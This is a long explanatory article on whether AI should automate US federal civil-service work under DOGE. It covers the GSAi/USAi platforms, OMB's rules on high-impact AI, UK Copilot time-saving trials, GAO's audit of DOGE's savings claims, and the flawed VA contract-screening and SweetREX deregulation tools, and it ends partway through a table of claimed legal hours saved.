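# Should AI automate civil service work? DOGE and similar government efficiency drives

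## What DOGE set out to automate, and the case for doing so

The civil service is the permanent, non-elected staff who carry out a government's work. Civil servants pay benefits, award contracts, hire colleagues and write the detailed rules that statutes leave open. Much of this work consists of reading and writing text, which large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can also do. Whether they should take over some of it became a political question in the United States in January 2025, when President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Its staff used AI to review contracts, rules and personnel while they cut the federal workforce. The dispute since then has combined three largely separate questions: whether AI saves labour and money, whether a language model can make or prepare official judgements, and whether automation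 removes checks on executive power.

### How DOGE worked and how it ended

Trump created DOGE, which was not a cabinet department despite its name, by executive order on January 20, 2025. The order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's “Department of Government Efficiency”* (2025), renamed the United States Digital Service, a federal technology team dating from 2014, as the United States DOGE Service and made it a separate unit within the Executive Office of the President. It also created a temporary organisation inside the service, due to end on July 4, 2026. Every agency head had to form a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Agencies had to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed, and lawsuits over data followed.

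Further orders in February 2025 required agency heads to prepare large-scale staff reductions, review regulations for repeal, and review contracts and grants for termination, according to *DOGE* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress. Agency heads also had to consult or coordinate with their DOGE teams on hiring plans, regulations and spending. Newhouse (2026) puts the resulting fall in the number of federal employees at more than 350,000.

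Officials gave conflicting accounts of who ran DOGE. Trump said in February 2025 that Elon Musk led the effort, but administration officials said Musk held no position in the DOGE Service. Formally, he was a senior adviser in the White House and a "special government employee", a status that allows at most 130 days of work a year. Amy Gleason became acting administrator of the DOGE Service on February 18, 2025, but Russell Vought later testified that Steve Davis, a senior adviser there, had led it. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. Musk and Davis left in May. GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel who held posts in the Executive Office of the President, and at least 128 of them had left by the end of January 2026. That count excludes team members who worked only in agencies, so the full size of the operation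 is unknown.

DOGE had faded well before it legally expired. Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), wrote on X that it no longer had centralised leadership, though its principles were alive (Nextgov, *DOGE no longer has 'centralized leadership' under White House tech team*). *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* (Williams, 2026) says it had effectively shut down by late 2025. When the temporary organisation expired on schedule, DOGE was claiming $215 billion in savings, compared with an original aim of $2 trillion. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found some of the posted estimates incorrect or unsupported. The US DOGE Service did not expire, and one of its officials told FedScoop in April 2026 that it was adding staff and working on agencies' technology strategies.

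### Four things "AI efficiency" can mean

In the mildest form of automation, AI assists an official who still does the work and makes the decisions. For example, a personnel specialist might ask a language model for a first draft of a job announcement, then correct and sign it.

Automation goes further because the AI does the task and an official at most approves the result. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, had nearly 200 AI bots running autonomously by September 2026, its chief information officer told Konkel (2026) in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*. So at least one large agency already uses full automation, though the number of bots is a poor measure of how much work they do or how much authority they have.

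AI can also help choose what to cut. DOGE staff used language models to identify contracts and regulations as candidates for termination or repeal. Any savings from this come almost entirely from cancelled contracts rather than from less time spent reading. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, describes growing concern that this use of AI makes agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

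Finally, a government can cut staff first and expect AI to fill the gap. According to the federal chief information officer, the administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses (Nextgov, 2026). An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said the department no longer had the people to keep a human in the loop, meaning someone who checks an AI output before it takes effect (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Assistance requires officials with time to read what the model produces, so deep staff cuts can turn assistance into automation without anyone having decided to automate.

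### The advocates' case

Advocates first argue that there is too much waste for manual review to find. Trump ordered agencies to record every contract and grant payment in a central system and to review their contracts and grants for termination or change. An office doing this by hand would have to take staff off current work to reread old contracts, and most would never get a second look. A language model can read all of them, and even a crude screen leaves people with a shorter list to check. On this view, the model should be compared with no review at all, because no careful auditor has unlimited time. The White House described the aim as eliminating "waste, bloat, and insularity" in *Implementing The President’s “Department of Government Efficiency” Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025).

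The argument is strong where the records themselves show the waste. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) lists duplicate software licences among the sources of DOGE's claimed savings, and when two licence entries match, one can be cancelled. Leases for underused offices are harder to judge, because someone has to know who uses the building. Ending diversity grants, which are also on the list, was a policy choice, and reading records faster could not show that the grants were waste.

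A second complaint is that procedures are slow. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote in *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee* that federal hiring takes 87 days on average. Government Executive (2026) quotes him as saying that "we owe job applicants and taxpayers a faster, better hiring process". Buying technology is slow too. Ryan Palmer leads AI architecture at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing. He described months of security authorisation and long trials of AI products that newer models then made pointless. He also said in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) that agencies were "solving the same problems over and over".

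Delay harms people, and the harm is easy to overlook because nobody records the applicant who took another job in week six. But the hiring figure is weaker evidence for automation than it seems. The administration's own target is 80 days, only a week less than the present average, and an average for the whole process doesn't show how much of the time is spent on reading and drafting, the steps that a language model could shorten.

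The last argument is constitutional. Voters elect a president, the Constitution gives that president the executive power, and civil servants hold theirs only by delegation. If permanent staff can slow or bury a lawful instruction, unelected people are overruling an election. Trump's orders use the language of accountability throughout. The workforce order opens with the purpose "to restore accountability to the American public". Under the spending order, which Ballotpedia reproduces as *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), government employees are to be "accountable to the American public". DOGE's staff also wrote in their last post that "accountable government" was not a temporary initiative.

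Even people who dislike this president can accept much of this argument, because a government that cannot carry out its decisions fails its voters whoever wins. But the argument has two gaps. First, members of Congress are elected too, and agencies must follow statutes as well as the president. Trump's order includes that limit, requiring everything to be "consistent with applicable law". Second, a right to direct officials is not by itself a reason to replace them with software. Advocates must also claim that officials obstruct lawful orders often enough to justify having fewer of them, which is the premise critics contest most.

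### From GSAi to USAi

DOGE's plans for AI became a product at GSA, whose leaders spoke of an "AI-first" strategy. Early in 2025 the agency gave 1,500 of its workers a custom chatbot, GSAi. WIRED's *DOGE Has Deployed Its GSAi Custom Chatbot for 1,500 Federal Workers* described this as a move to automate tasks that people had done before, during a purge of the workforce. GSAi handled "general" tasks much as ChatGPT does, in a form safe for government use, and the article's subheading described it as "about as good as an intern." The DOGE team hoped to use it later to analyse contracts.

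In August 2025 GSA built on GSAi to launch USAi, a shared platform where staff across the government can use models from several companies. By then the official purpose had become more modest, assisting workers rather than automating their work. GSA spoke of helping with time-consuming tasks such as summarising documents, FedScoop reported. Automation remained an ambition, but for a later stage. Zachary Whitman's strategy for the agency (Whitman, 2025) sorts GSA's AI work into three tiers, with the general chatbot at the bottom as a means of "cultural adoption" and deeper changes to programmes higher up.

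More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging a platform fee plus usage costs (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). GSA's separate agreement with OpenAI for ChatGPT, which runs through 2028, also switched to charging by usage (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). To show a saving, an agency now has to weigh these charges against the staff hours the tools save.

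The public will also use these systems. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services, and Trump ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with it (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*).

### The rules: M-24-10 and M-25-21

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's 2024 OMB memo on how agencies may use AI, with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025). Much of the policy stayed the same despite the change of administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. Both require agencies to have minimum safeguards and a governance structure in place before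 they use AI in risky ways. M-25-21 also kept chief AI officers, agency governance boards, an interagency council and public inventories of AI uses, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

M-25-21 loosened federal AI policy partly by changing how AI is classified and partly by changing the role of chief AI officers. It replaced M-24-10's separate classes for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety with a single class, "high-impact AI", which JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* interprets as a narrower focus on systems with demonstrable, significant consequences. Chief AI officers are now to act as "change agents and AI advocates", according to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, "rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy." This makes the official responsible for policing an agency's AI also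 responsible for promoting it.

AI counts as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
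- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive and classified information

OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions on benefits, fraud detection, risk assessments in policing and immigration, and federal hiring and firing. Before using AI for these purposes, an agency must test the system and write an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer inside the agency examines. The agency must also monitor results, train operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. If it cannot comply, it must stop using the AI.

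Limited pilots are exempt from these requirements. A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The Department of Defense does not have to inventory its individual uses of AI, so the Defense Logistics Agency's bots may not appear on any public list.

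### Applying the category to hiring

The classification depends almost entirely on the words "principal basis", which OPM interpreted narrowly in August 2026. Its memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), was meant for agencies that OPM thought too cautious. Although hiring is on OMB's presumed list, OPM concludes that most common uses fall outside the category, provided that an official does more than sign off, by independently reviewing the material and reaching a conclusion that stands without the AI.

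| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting job announcements | an official revises the draft and checks it against the governing standards | the official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Drafting interview questions and qualification requirements | officials validate them against the job's actual duties | nobody performs and documents that validation before use |
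| Screening résumés for minimum qualifications | an official reviews the whole application and justifies the result from it | officials ratify the output without reviewing the record |
| Recommending whom to reject | an official traces the reasons to evidence in the application | the official merely restates the AI's reasons |

If a tool falls outside the category, the agency does not have to do the testing, impact assessment and monitoring, though ordinary hiring law still applies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the result for applicant screening. Anex-Ries told FedScoop for *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool's summary or recommendation can weigh heavily on who gets a job, yet no minimum safeguards apply to it.

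OPM's test is sensible in principle, but passing it takes time. Reviewing each full application uses up part of the time that the AI was supposed to save, although a summary with references to the right pages would still speed up the reading. If officials skip the review, they save that time, but the use becomes high-impact and the agency must apply every required safeguard. Whether they do the review depends on how many officials are left and how many applications each has to get through. At an agency as short of reviewers as the Department of Agriculture, officials will be tempted to skip it.

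## Efficiency: time saved, jobs cut and money saved

The claim that AI makes government cheaper depends on four steps: AI saves officials time, managers pool the saved time into whole jobs, those jobs are cut without making services worse, and the budget falls by what they cost. Each step needs its own evidence. If an official finishes the day's email half an hour early, the government saves no money unless someone eventually leaves the payroll.

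### How much time AI saves

The best-known estimate of time saved comes from a UK trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel. The Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations from the end of September to December 2024. According to its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days over a full year.

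The time savings are users' own estimates, as nobody timed their work. A survey towards the end of the trial asked users to choose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts used the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Only 7,115 people answered, about a third of those with licences, and 17% of them noticed no clear saving. Enthusiasts may well have been more likely to reply, and there was no comparison group.

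The Department for Business and Trade (2025), one of the 12 organisations, studied its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*. It analysed 300 diaries in which staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without. Unlike the larger trial, it counted the time as a loss if a user discarded the output or did the task only because Copilot was there. This correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and turned a gain of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours a task.

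The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results out of five.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
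| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one unusually good or bad performer could produce any of these gaps. Still, the Copilot users were slower and less accurate in the timed test, although staff had reported in their diaries that Copilot sped up data analysis. This mismatch is a reason to be wary of the self-reported figures generally.

According to the department's usage logs, licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, just over one a day, so each action would have had to save more than 20 minutes to reach the headline figure. The cross-government survey probably overrepresented heavy users, since 39% of its respondents said they used Copilot several times a day, while only about 30% of the department's licence holders used it at all on an average working day.

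The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. But the department collected little data on productivity, so this is weak evidence against a gain. Some users said they had moved on to more valuable work, while others had used the time for training or a lunchtime walk.

The most careful British estimate is also the lowest. In *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences, then adjusted for their jobs, characteristics and keenness on AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The comparison group is an improvement, but the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, there were no measurements from before the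 trial, and the time savings were again self-reported.

An American estimate is in the same range. Gray Barrett, who leads the State Department's effort to get staff using AI, estimates that its chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week (5% of a 40-hour week), Will reported in October 2026.

The British trials tested a product from late 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current systems could save. Natalie Buda Smith, the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy, said at the same event as Barrett that many tools had improved dramatically over the past year. An AI agent that completes a whole task could save much more than an assistant that tidies an email. None of these evaluations could show this, because they didn't count finished work, such as correct decisions per official before and after AI was introduced.

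### From minutes to posts

A standard British civil service day is 7.4 hours, or 444 minutes. Saving 26 minutes a day frees about 6% of working time, which in an organisation of 1,000 people equals the time of about 59 employees. Saving 19 minutes a day equals the time of about 43.

These time savings allow managers to cut posts only if they can pool the minutes. It takes 17 people saving 26 minutes each to free one person's day. If all 17 decide the same kind of claim from a shared queue, 16 of them can absorb the last one's cases and managers can cut that post. If they do different jobs, such as lawyer, statistician and press officer, each has slightly less work but no post can be cut. The most careful trial, at the Department for Work and Pensions, gave licences only to central office staff, so it didn't measure savings among Jobcentre staff, whose time would probably be easiest to pool.

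Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* that the time saved would let staff concentrate on "faster, more personalized support". Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions reported spending the time they saved on project delivery and strategic planning. These are good uses of officials' time, but they don't reduce the wage bill. The government of the day wanted £45 billion a year in productivity savings across the public sector, with AI central to the strategy, according to *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025). Better service at the same cost can count as a productivity gain, so a government could meet much of such a target without reducing its spending.

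### Why federal jobs disappeared

The American cuts did not happen this way. OPM's *Workforce Changes* puts the net fall in federal employees at 258,108 between January 20, 2025 and September 2026, with some defence data missing. Other counts are higher. Just the News' *Federal workforce down 340,000 under Trump, nearing Clinton-era record, jobs data show* uses jobs data instead of personnel records. The official figures may become harder to check, because OPM took two public dashboards offline while it reviewed the data behind them (Heckman, 2026, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*).

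OPM attributes the fall to a hiring freeze, early retirement incentives, layoffs and the Deferred Resignation Program, under which 141,084 employees agreed to leave in return for months of paid leave. It does not list AI as a cause. A resignation offer removes whoever accepts it, rather than the posts whose tasks a manager has found software can do. The people with the best prospects elsewhere have the most reason to accept.

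AI came afterwards, as a way to cope with vacancies that already existed. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called human review "untenable", said at a conference in Washington in October 2026 that AI tools should "do the work, and then report back to us". Will reported that Rojas wanted the tools to have minimal privileges and be continuously monitored. That plan may turn out to be workable.

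Unions first objected to the resignation offer itself. Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union, said in January 2025 that nobody should regard the offer as voluntary, given the pressure on staff. He also said that purging career employees would cause chaos for people who depend on the government. The administration replied on efficiency grounds, with OPM telling employees that the country would prosper if people moved from lower-productivity public jobs to higher-productivity private ones. This argument depends on the government being able to do without those employees' work or get it done some other way.

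Rehiring is one test of that assumption. Agencies have refilled 20,600 of the posts that deferred resignations emptied, according to an analysis reported in Newhouse (2026), *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*. OPM disputed the findings and pointed out that, on the same analysis, about 85% of the 141,084 leavers had not been replaced, which is consistent with the 20,600 figure. Agencies evidently still needed the work in the posts they refilled. The empty posts are harder to interpret, because an agency under hiring restrictions leaves a post vacant whether or not it needs someone in it.

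Job by job, the picture is clearer. Overall hiring in 2026 was about a quarter below normal, found Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, who compared January to August with the same months of 2015 to 2024. But the average hides near-total stops in particular occupations:

- The government hired one food inspector, against nearly 300 in a typical January to August.
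- The Department of Veterans Affairs hired six disability claims examiners, against about 1,000. Some 2,600 have left since January 2025.
- The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) hired one revenue agent, against about 370.
- The IRS did hire 822 tax examiners, but 821 of them on temporary or fixed-term contracts.

Claims examiners and tax examiners read files and apply rules to them, so a language model might take over part of their work. Yet the IRS went back to hiring people. The short contracts would make sense if an agency expected software to do the job in a few years, but equally if it lacked permission to make permanent appointments. A food inspector has to be in the plant, whatever the software can do.

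Government Executive reported that GSA, the agency behind USAi, was also looking to "meaningfully increase" hiring by August 2026, after its buildings service had lost more than 2,500 employees. In November, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, and OPM's Scott Kupor urged students at Texas Christian University to consider federal careers. *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) contrasts this effort with the administration's own cuts.

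### Cuts in Britain and Argentina

In Britain, too, the savings target came before the evidence about AI. In March 2025 Rachel Reeves, chancellor in Keir Starmer's government, set out to cut departments' running costs by 15% by the end of the decade and expected about 10,000 jobs to go. AI was supposed to help departments manage on the smaller budgets. The Government Digital Service published its Copilot results in June, and no replaced posts were reported in the trials.

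Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, copied DOGE more directly. After winning control of ten English councils in May 2025, it set up a unit with the same name, starting in Kent. The unit promised to use AI and forensic auditing to look for waste. Under the plan, AI proposes cuts, but councillors still have to vote for them. The unit also has less to find than DOGE had in Washington, because county councils spend much of their money on social care that the law requires them to provide.

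Argentina's cuts began before DOGE. President Javier Milei halved the number of ministries in December 2023 and let thousands of temporary state contracts lapse over the following months. These first cuts were meant to shrink the state and did not depend on AI taking over the work.

### Lost expertise and surviving procedure

Whether services survive such cuts depends on who leaves. Don Kettl, a scholar of public administration, points out in *The number of federal employees is down* (Kettl, 2026) that the federal workforce at the start of Trump's second term was about the same size as under Ronald Reagan, although the population and federal spending had grown a great deal. On that view, the workforce wasn't bloated to begin with. Kettl's main complaint is the "hemorrhage of experts", which he blames for trouble at the Federal Aviation Administration and other agencies. Akram (2026), in *The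 biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left*, argues similarly that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size.

This matters for AI because someone has to notice when the output is wrong. An experienced claims examiner is more likely than a new hire to notice that a fluent summary has left out a decisive medical record. With six new examiners in eight months, there are also few new hires to train.

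Other critics complain that governments lack state capacity, the ability to carry out what they have decided to do. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service (now the US DOGE Service), is one of them. *Recoding America* (2023), her book, argues that the cause is decades of accumulated rules and procedures. In California's unemployment office during the pandemic, for example, a claims worker with 17 years' experience still called himself the new guy because the rules took so long to learn. Hiring thousands of people slowed the office down because the few who understood the system had to stop and train them.

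If Pahlka is right, both sides of the argument about headcount overlook the procedures themselves. Adding staff did not fix California's backlog, and cutting staff would not have fixed it either. An assistant that fills in a needless form faster saves a few minutes, but abolishing the form saves all the time spent completing and checking it. AI could help by finding duplicates in thousands of pages of rules, but someone must still know which steps the law requires, which protect applicants from mistakes and which are only habit. The people who know this are mostly the long-serving experts whose departure worries Kettl, so a government that wants to simplify its procedures has good reason to do it before they leave.

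### What DOGE's savings claims were worth

DOGE published its savings claims on a web page called the Wall of Receipts, which GAO audited in August 2026. DOGE claimed to have saved $110.3 billion, with $61 billion from contracts, $49.2 billion from grants and the small remainder from leases. Some headlines misreported this total as the amount by which DOGE had overstated its savings.

DOGE said it calculated contract savings by taking the most the government could spend under a contract, including options not yet taken up, and subtracting what the government had already committed. But lowering that maximum saves nothing if the agency was never going to spend that much. DOGE also did not apply the method consistently, and GAO could reproduce only 27.5% of the claimed contract savings with it. Federal procurement records linked 43.2% of the claimed savings to contracts that agencies had fully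 or partly terminated, though those records are incomplete for USAID, the dismantled foreign aid agency.

GAO then went through 21 defence and health contracts in detail. DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion on them, and the auditors found $77.8 million in freed funds, about 1%. That percentage should not be applied to the whole list. The sample was not representative, two contracts made up $5.7 billion of the claims, and GAO left out reductions in ceilings that may yet avoid some future spending. The individual cases are informative all the same:

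- DOGE claimed $1.7 billion on an IT contract serving more than 700 military medical facilities. After defence officials explained the work, DOGE agreed to leave the contract alone. Nobody cut anything, and the claim stayed on the page.
- DOGE claimed $4 billion on an Air Force contract to modernise IT at its bases. The Air Force had lowered the ceiling by $3.75 billion, and an official said it could be raised again if the work required it.
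- DOGE claimed more than $28 million on a financial management contract. The Air Force then extended that contract by six months and gave the same company a new one, without competition, for $27.4 million to complete the same work.

The last case shows how a cancellation can cost money. A senior Air Force contracting official told the auditors that this approach can raise labour rates and add transition costs.

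DOGE gave GAO too little information to verify the method behind 96% of the claimed grant savings. Some of those savings may be real, but nobody outside DOGE can tell which, and DOGE did not answer the auditors' questions. GSA was already ending 108 of the 264 listed leases before DOGE existed, and GAO put the savings on the whole list at $31.8 million, against $113 million claimed. In one case the government tried to withdraw a termination, the building's owner refused, and the new lease cost over $1.5 million a year more. Leases are only about a thousandth of the $110 billion, so these errors are better evidence of how careful DOGE was than of how accurate the total is.

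GAO did not produce a corrected total, and said it could not determine from the available data whether DOGE had overstated or understated its contract and grant savings. It did not measure what the public lost when a programme ended, or separate the cuts that AI had suggested from the rest. It also left out the other $105 billion or so of DOGE's $215 billion claim, which includes programme changes, regulatory savings and workforce reductions, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The audit therefore did not cover savings from a smaller payroll, which the efficiency argument promises.

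By GAO's count, spending in the audited categories (contracts, grants and leases) rose from $1.97 trillion in fiscal year 2024 to $2.04 trillion in fiscal year 2025, although DOGE was at work for more than eight months of fiscal 2025. Spending might have risen faster without DOGE, so the increase doesn't prove that DOGE saved nothing.

Payroll savings also began late. Employees who took deferred resignation drew full pay and benefits while on leave, most until the end of September 2025 and some who were eligible to retire until the end of December. An accurate estimate of what the job cuts saved would subtract that pay, the cost of recruiting and training 20,600 replacements, and the fees agencies now pay for AI.

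## Judgement: what happens when a language model prepares official decisions

Whatever a tool saves, someone still has to ask whether it reaches sound decisions. Critics often blame bad results on "AI" in general, but they come from three separate faults:

- An error of fact: the model misreads a document or invents something. Stronger models do this less.
- A bad instruction: the user asks the wrong question, or leaves out information that the model needs. A stronger model may notice the problem, but it cannot supply a policy that nobody has settled.
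- Missing reasons: nobody at the agency can explain why the decision came out as it did. A stronger model can hide this fault, because it writes a more convincing explanation for whatever result it has produced.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The best-documented case is a contract-screening tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the tool's code and the list of flagged contracts, and published an account of the code in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started working for DOGE at the VA on March 17, 2025. He finished the first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

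The tool used a language model to extract basic facts from each contract, such as its number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. For both steps the model received only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words. Its instructions were to spare "direct patient care" and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

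Some of the results were factually wrong. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. According to ProPublica's separate analysis of the prompts, it sometimes had an outdated version of the contract and sometimes took the wrong number from the page. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA had already paid for, when OpenAI's newer models could take in more than 50 times as much text. A current model would avoid most of these mistakes, but the VA didn't need a model to find the contracts' values, since the correct figures were in USASpending, a public database.

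The instructions caused deeper problems. Nearly all of the model's justifications included some form of the phrase "direct patient care", which the prompt left vague. Internet service for VA offices failed that test because it was "multiple layers removed" from treating patients. The model also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The first pass had marked every field "not found", and the model assumed that the contract was administrative. The prompt's later clarifications addressed cases where the model had flagged too little, but not cases where it had flagged too much.

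A stronger model that read the whole document would have recognised the ceiling lifts, and it might also have identified the internet as necessary for a hospital system. But the tool flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could take over the work. Even a stronger model could not have determined whether the VA had enough staff to do that during a hiring freeze unless someone had supplied that information.

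Lavingia admitted the flaws. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said he passed a ranked list to VA employees, who corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended "without human review". VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said decisions followed multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

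The numbers give this reply some support. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, far fewer than the tool had flagged, so most flags had not led to a cancellation at that point. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. Staff might have picked the same contracts without the tool.

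The quality of the review is harder to establish. VA employees said they could not see who made the final decisions, and members of Congress had asked for details without success. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited them to 255 characters, too few to explain what a hospital would lose.

Lavingia also argued that manual review was impossible within the executive order's 30-day deadline because "you have 90,000 contracts". If each contract took ten minutes, reviewing them all would take 15,000 hours, or about a month of full-time work for 94 people. The VA, which puts the number of contracts at 76,000, had nearly 500,000 employees, so it could have done at least a first sort by hand, though one engineer could not.

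A better defence of the tool is that 94 people who understand VA contracts are hard to spare. AI screening would leave 2,000 contracts to review, which would occupy about 13 people for a month at a full hour per contract. That is a real saving if the screening is reasonably accurate. Otherwise, the reviewers would spend the month clearing wrongly flagged contracts, such as those for ceiling lifts, while wasteful contracts that the model missed went unread.

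### SweetREX and the default of deletion

DOGE next applied AI to regulations. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that a leaked DOGE presentation proposed using AI to review about 200,000 federal rules and delete 100,000 of them by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. A White House spokesperson replied that the work was at an early stage and that "no single plan has been approved".

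The tool is also known as SweetREX, after Christopher Sweet, the DOGE associate who created it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) released the tool's reviewer guide and slides as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, which describes the procedure. The model reads a section of a regulation together with the statutes that authorise it, then records in a spreadsheet row whether a statute requires the section and which clauses could be removed. Policy staff and lawyers mark whether they agree. Software uses their answers to draft the proposed rule, later groups the public's comments by argument, and drafts the final rule.

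This was better designed than the VA tool in one respect, because the model was given the relevant law. But only some of the nine criteria for deletion are questions of law.

| A regulation is a candidate for deletion if it | What the answer requires |
| --- | --- |
| 1. lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute | legal interpretation |
| 2. raises serious constitutional concerns | legal interpretation |
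| 3. rests on an unlawful delegation of legislative power | legal interpretation |
| 4. addresses a major issue without clear authorisation from Congress | legal interpretation, and a view of what is major |
| 5. imposes private costs that appear to outweigh public benefits | policy judgement, and evidence of both |
| 6. impedes innovation or economic development without justification | policy judgement |
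| 7. unduly burdens small or private businesses | policy judgement |
| 8. merely restates the statute | comparison of two texts |
| 9. classifies or treats people differently by race, regardless of intent | close reading, and a legal or policy view of when that is acceptable |

Language models are well suited to comparing texts, but weighing a rule's costs against its benefits takes evidence about both. The slide on the model's inputs lists only statutory material, so even a strong model would have to rely on whatever it had learned in training. The guide also presents all nine criteria as tests of "compliance", so a reviewer may see a policy preference described as a legal defect.

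The review procedure favoured deletion as well. DOGE's instructions made the proposed eliminations "the default case". A reviewer who wanted to keep a section that the model would delete had to write about three to four sentences explaining why it was essential. Deleting a section that the model would keep took about one sentence of explanation, and agreeing with a deletion normally took none.

A president who wants fewer rules can reasonably make officials defend the existing ones, and four sentences are not much to ask of someone who knows the programme. But over a thousand sections the extra writing adds up, which gives a hurried reviewer a reason to agree to repeal. The arrangement also fits poorly with the law, because an agency has to justify a repeal in public, and the guide required the fewest reasons for that choice.

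According to the leaked presentation, the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections at HUD in under two weeks. The Daily Beast reported these as deleted regulations, but a decision in the spreadsheet is only a step towards a repeal. One HUD employee said that the tool had misread the law and wrongly reported that the drafters of several regulations had misunderstood it. A better model would make this error less often. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a person familiar with the documents said that the documents and the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, don't show whether any HUD repeal came from SweetREX. HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool.

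DOGE promised large savings of time. One slide gives the average hours of legal work per regulatory section:

| Stage | Lawyers alone | Lawyers with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research what the statute requires | 6 (implied by the total) | 1.2 (implied by the total) |
| Draft the proposed rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and answer comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 36 | 2.4 |

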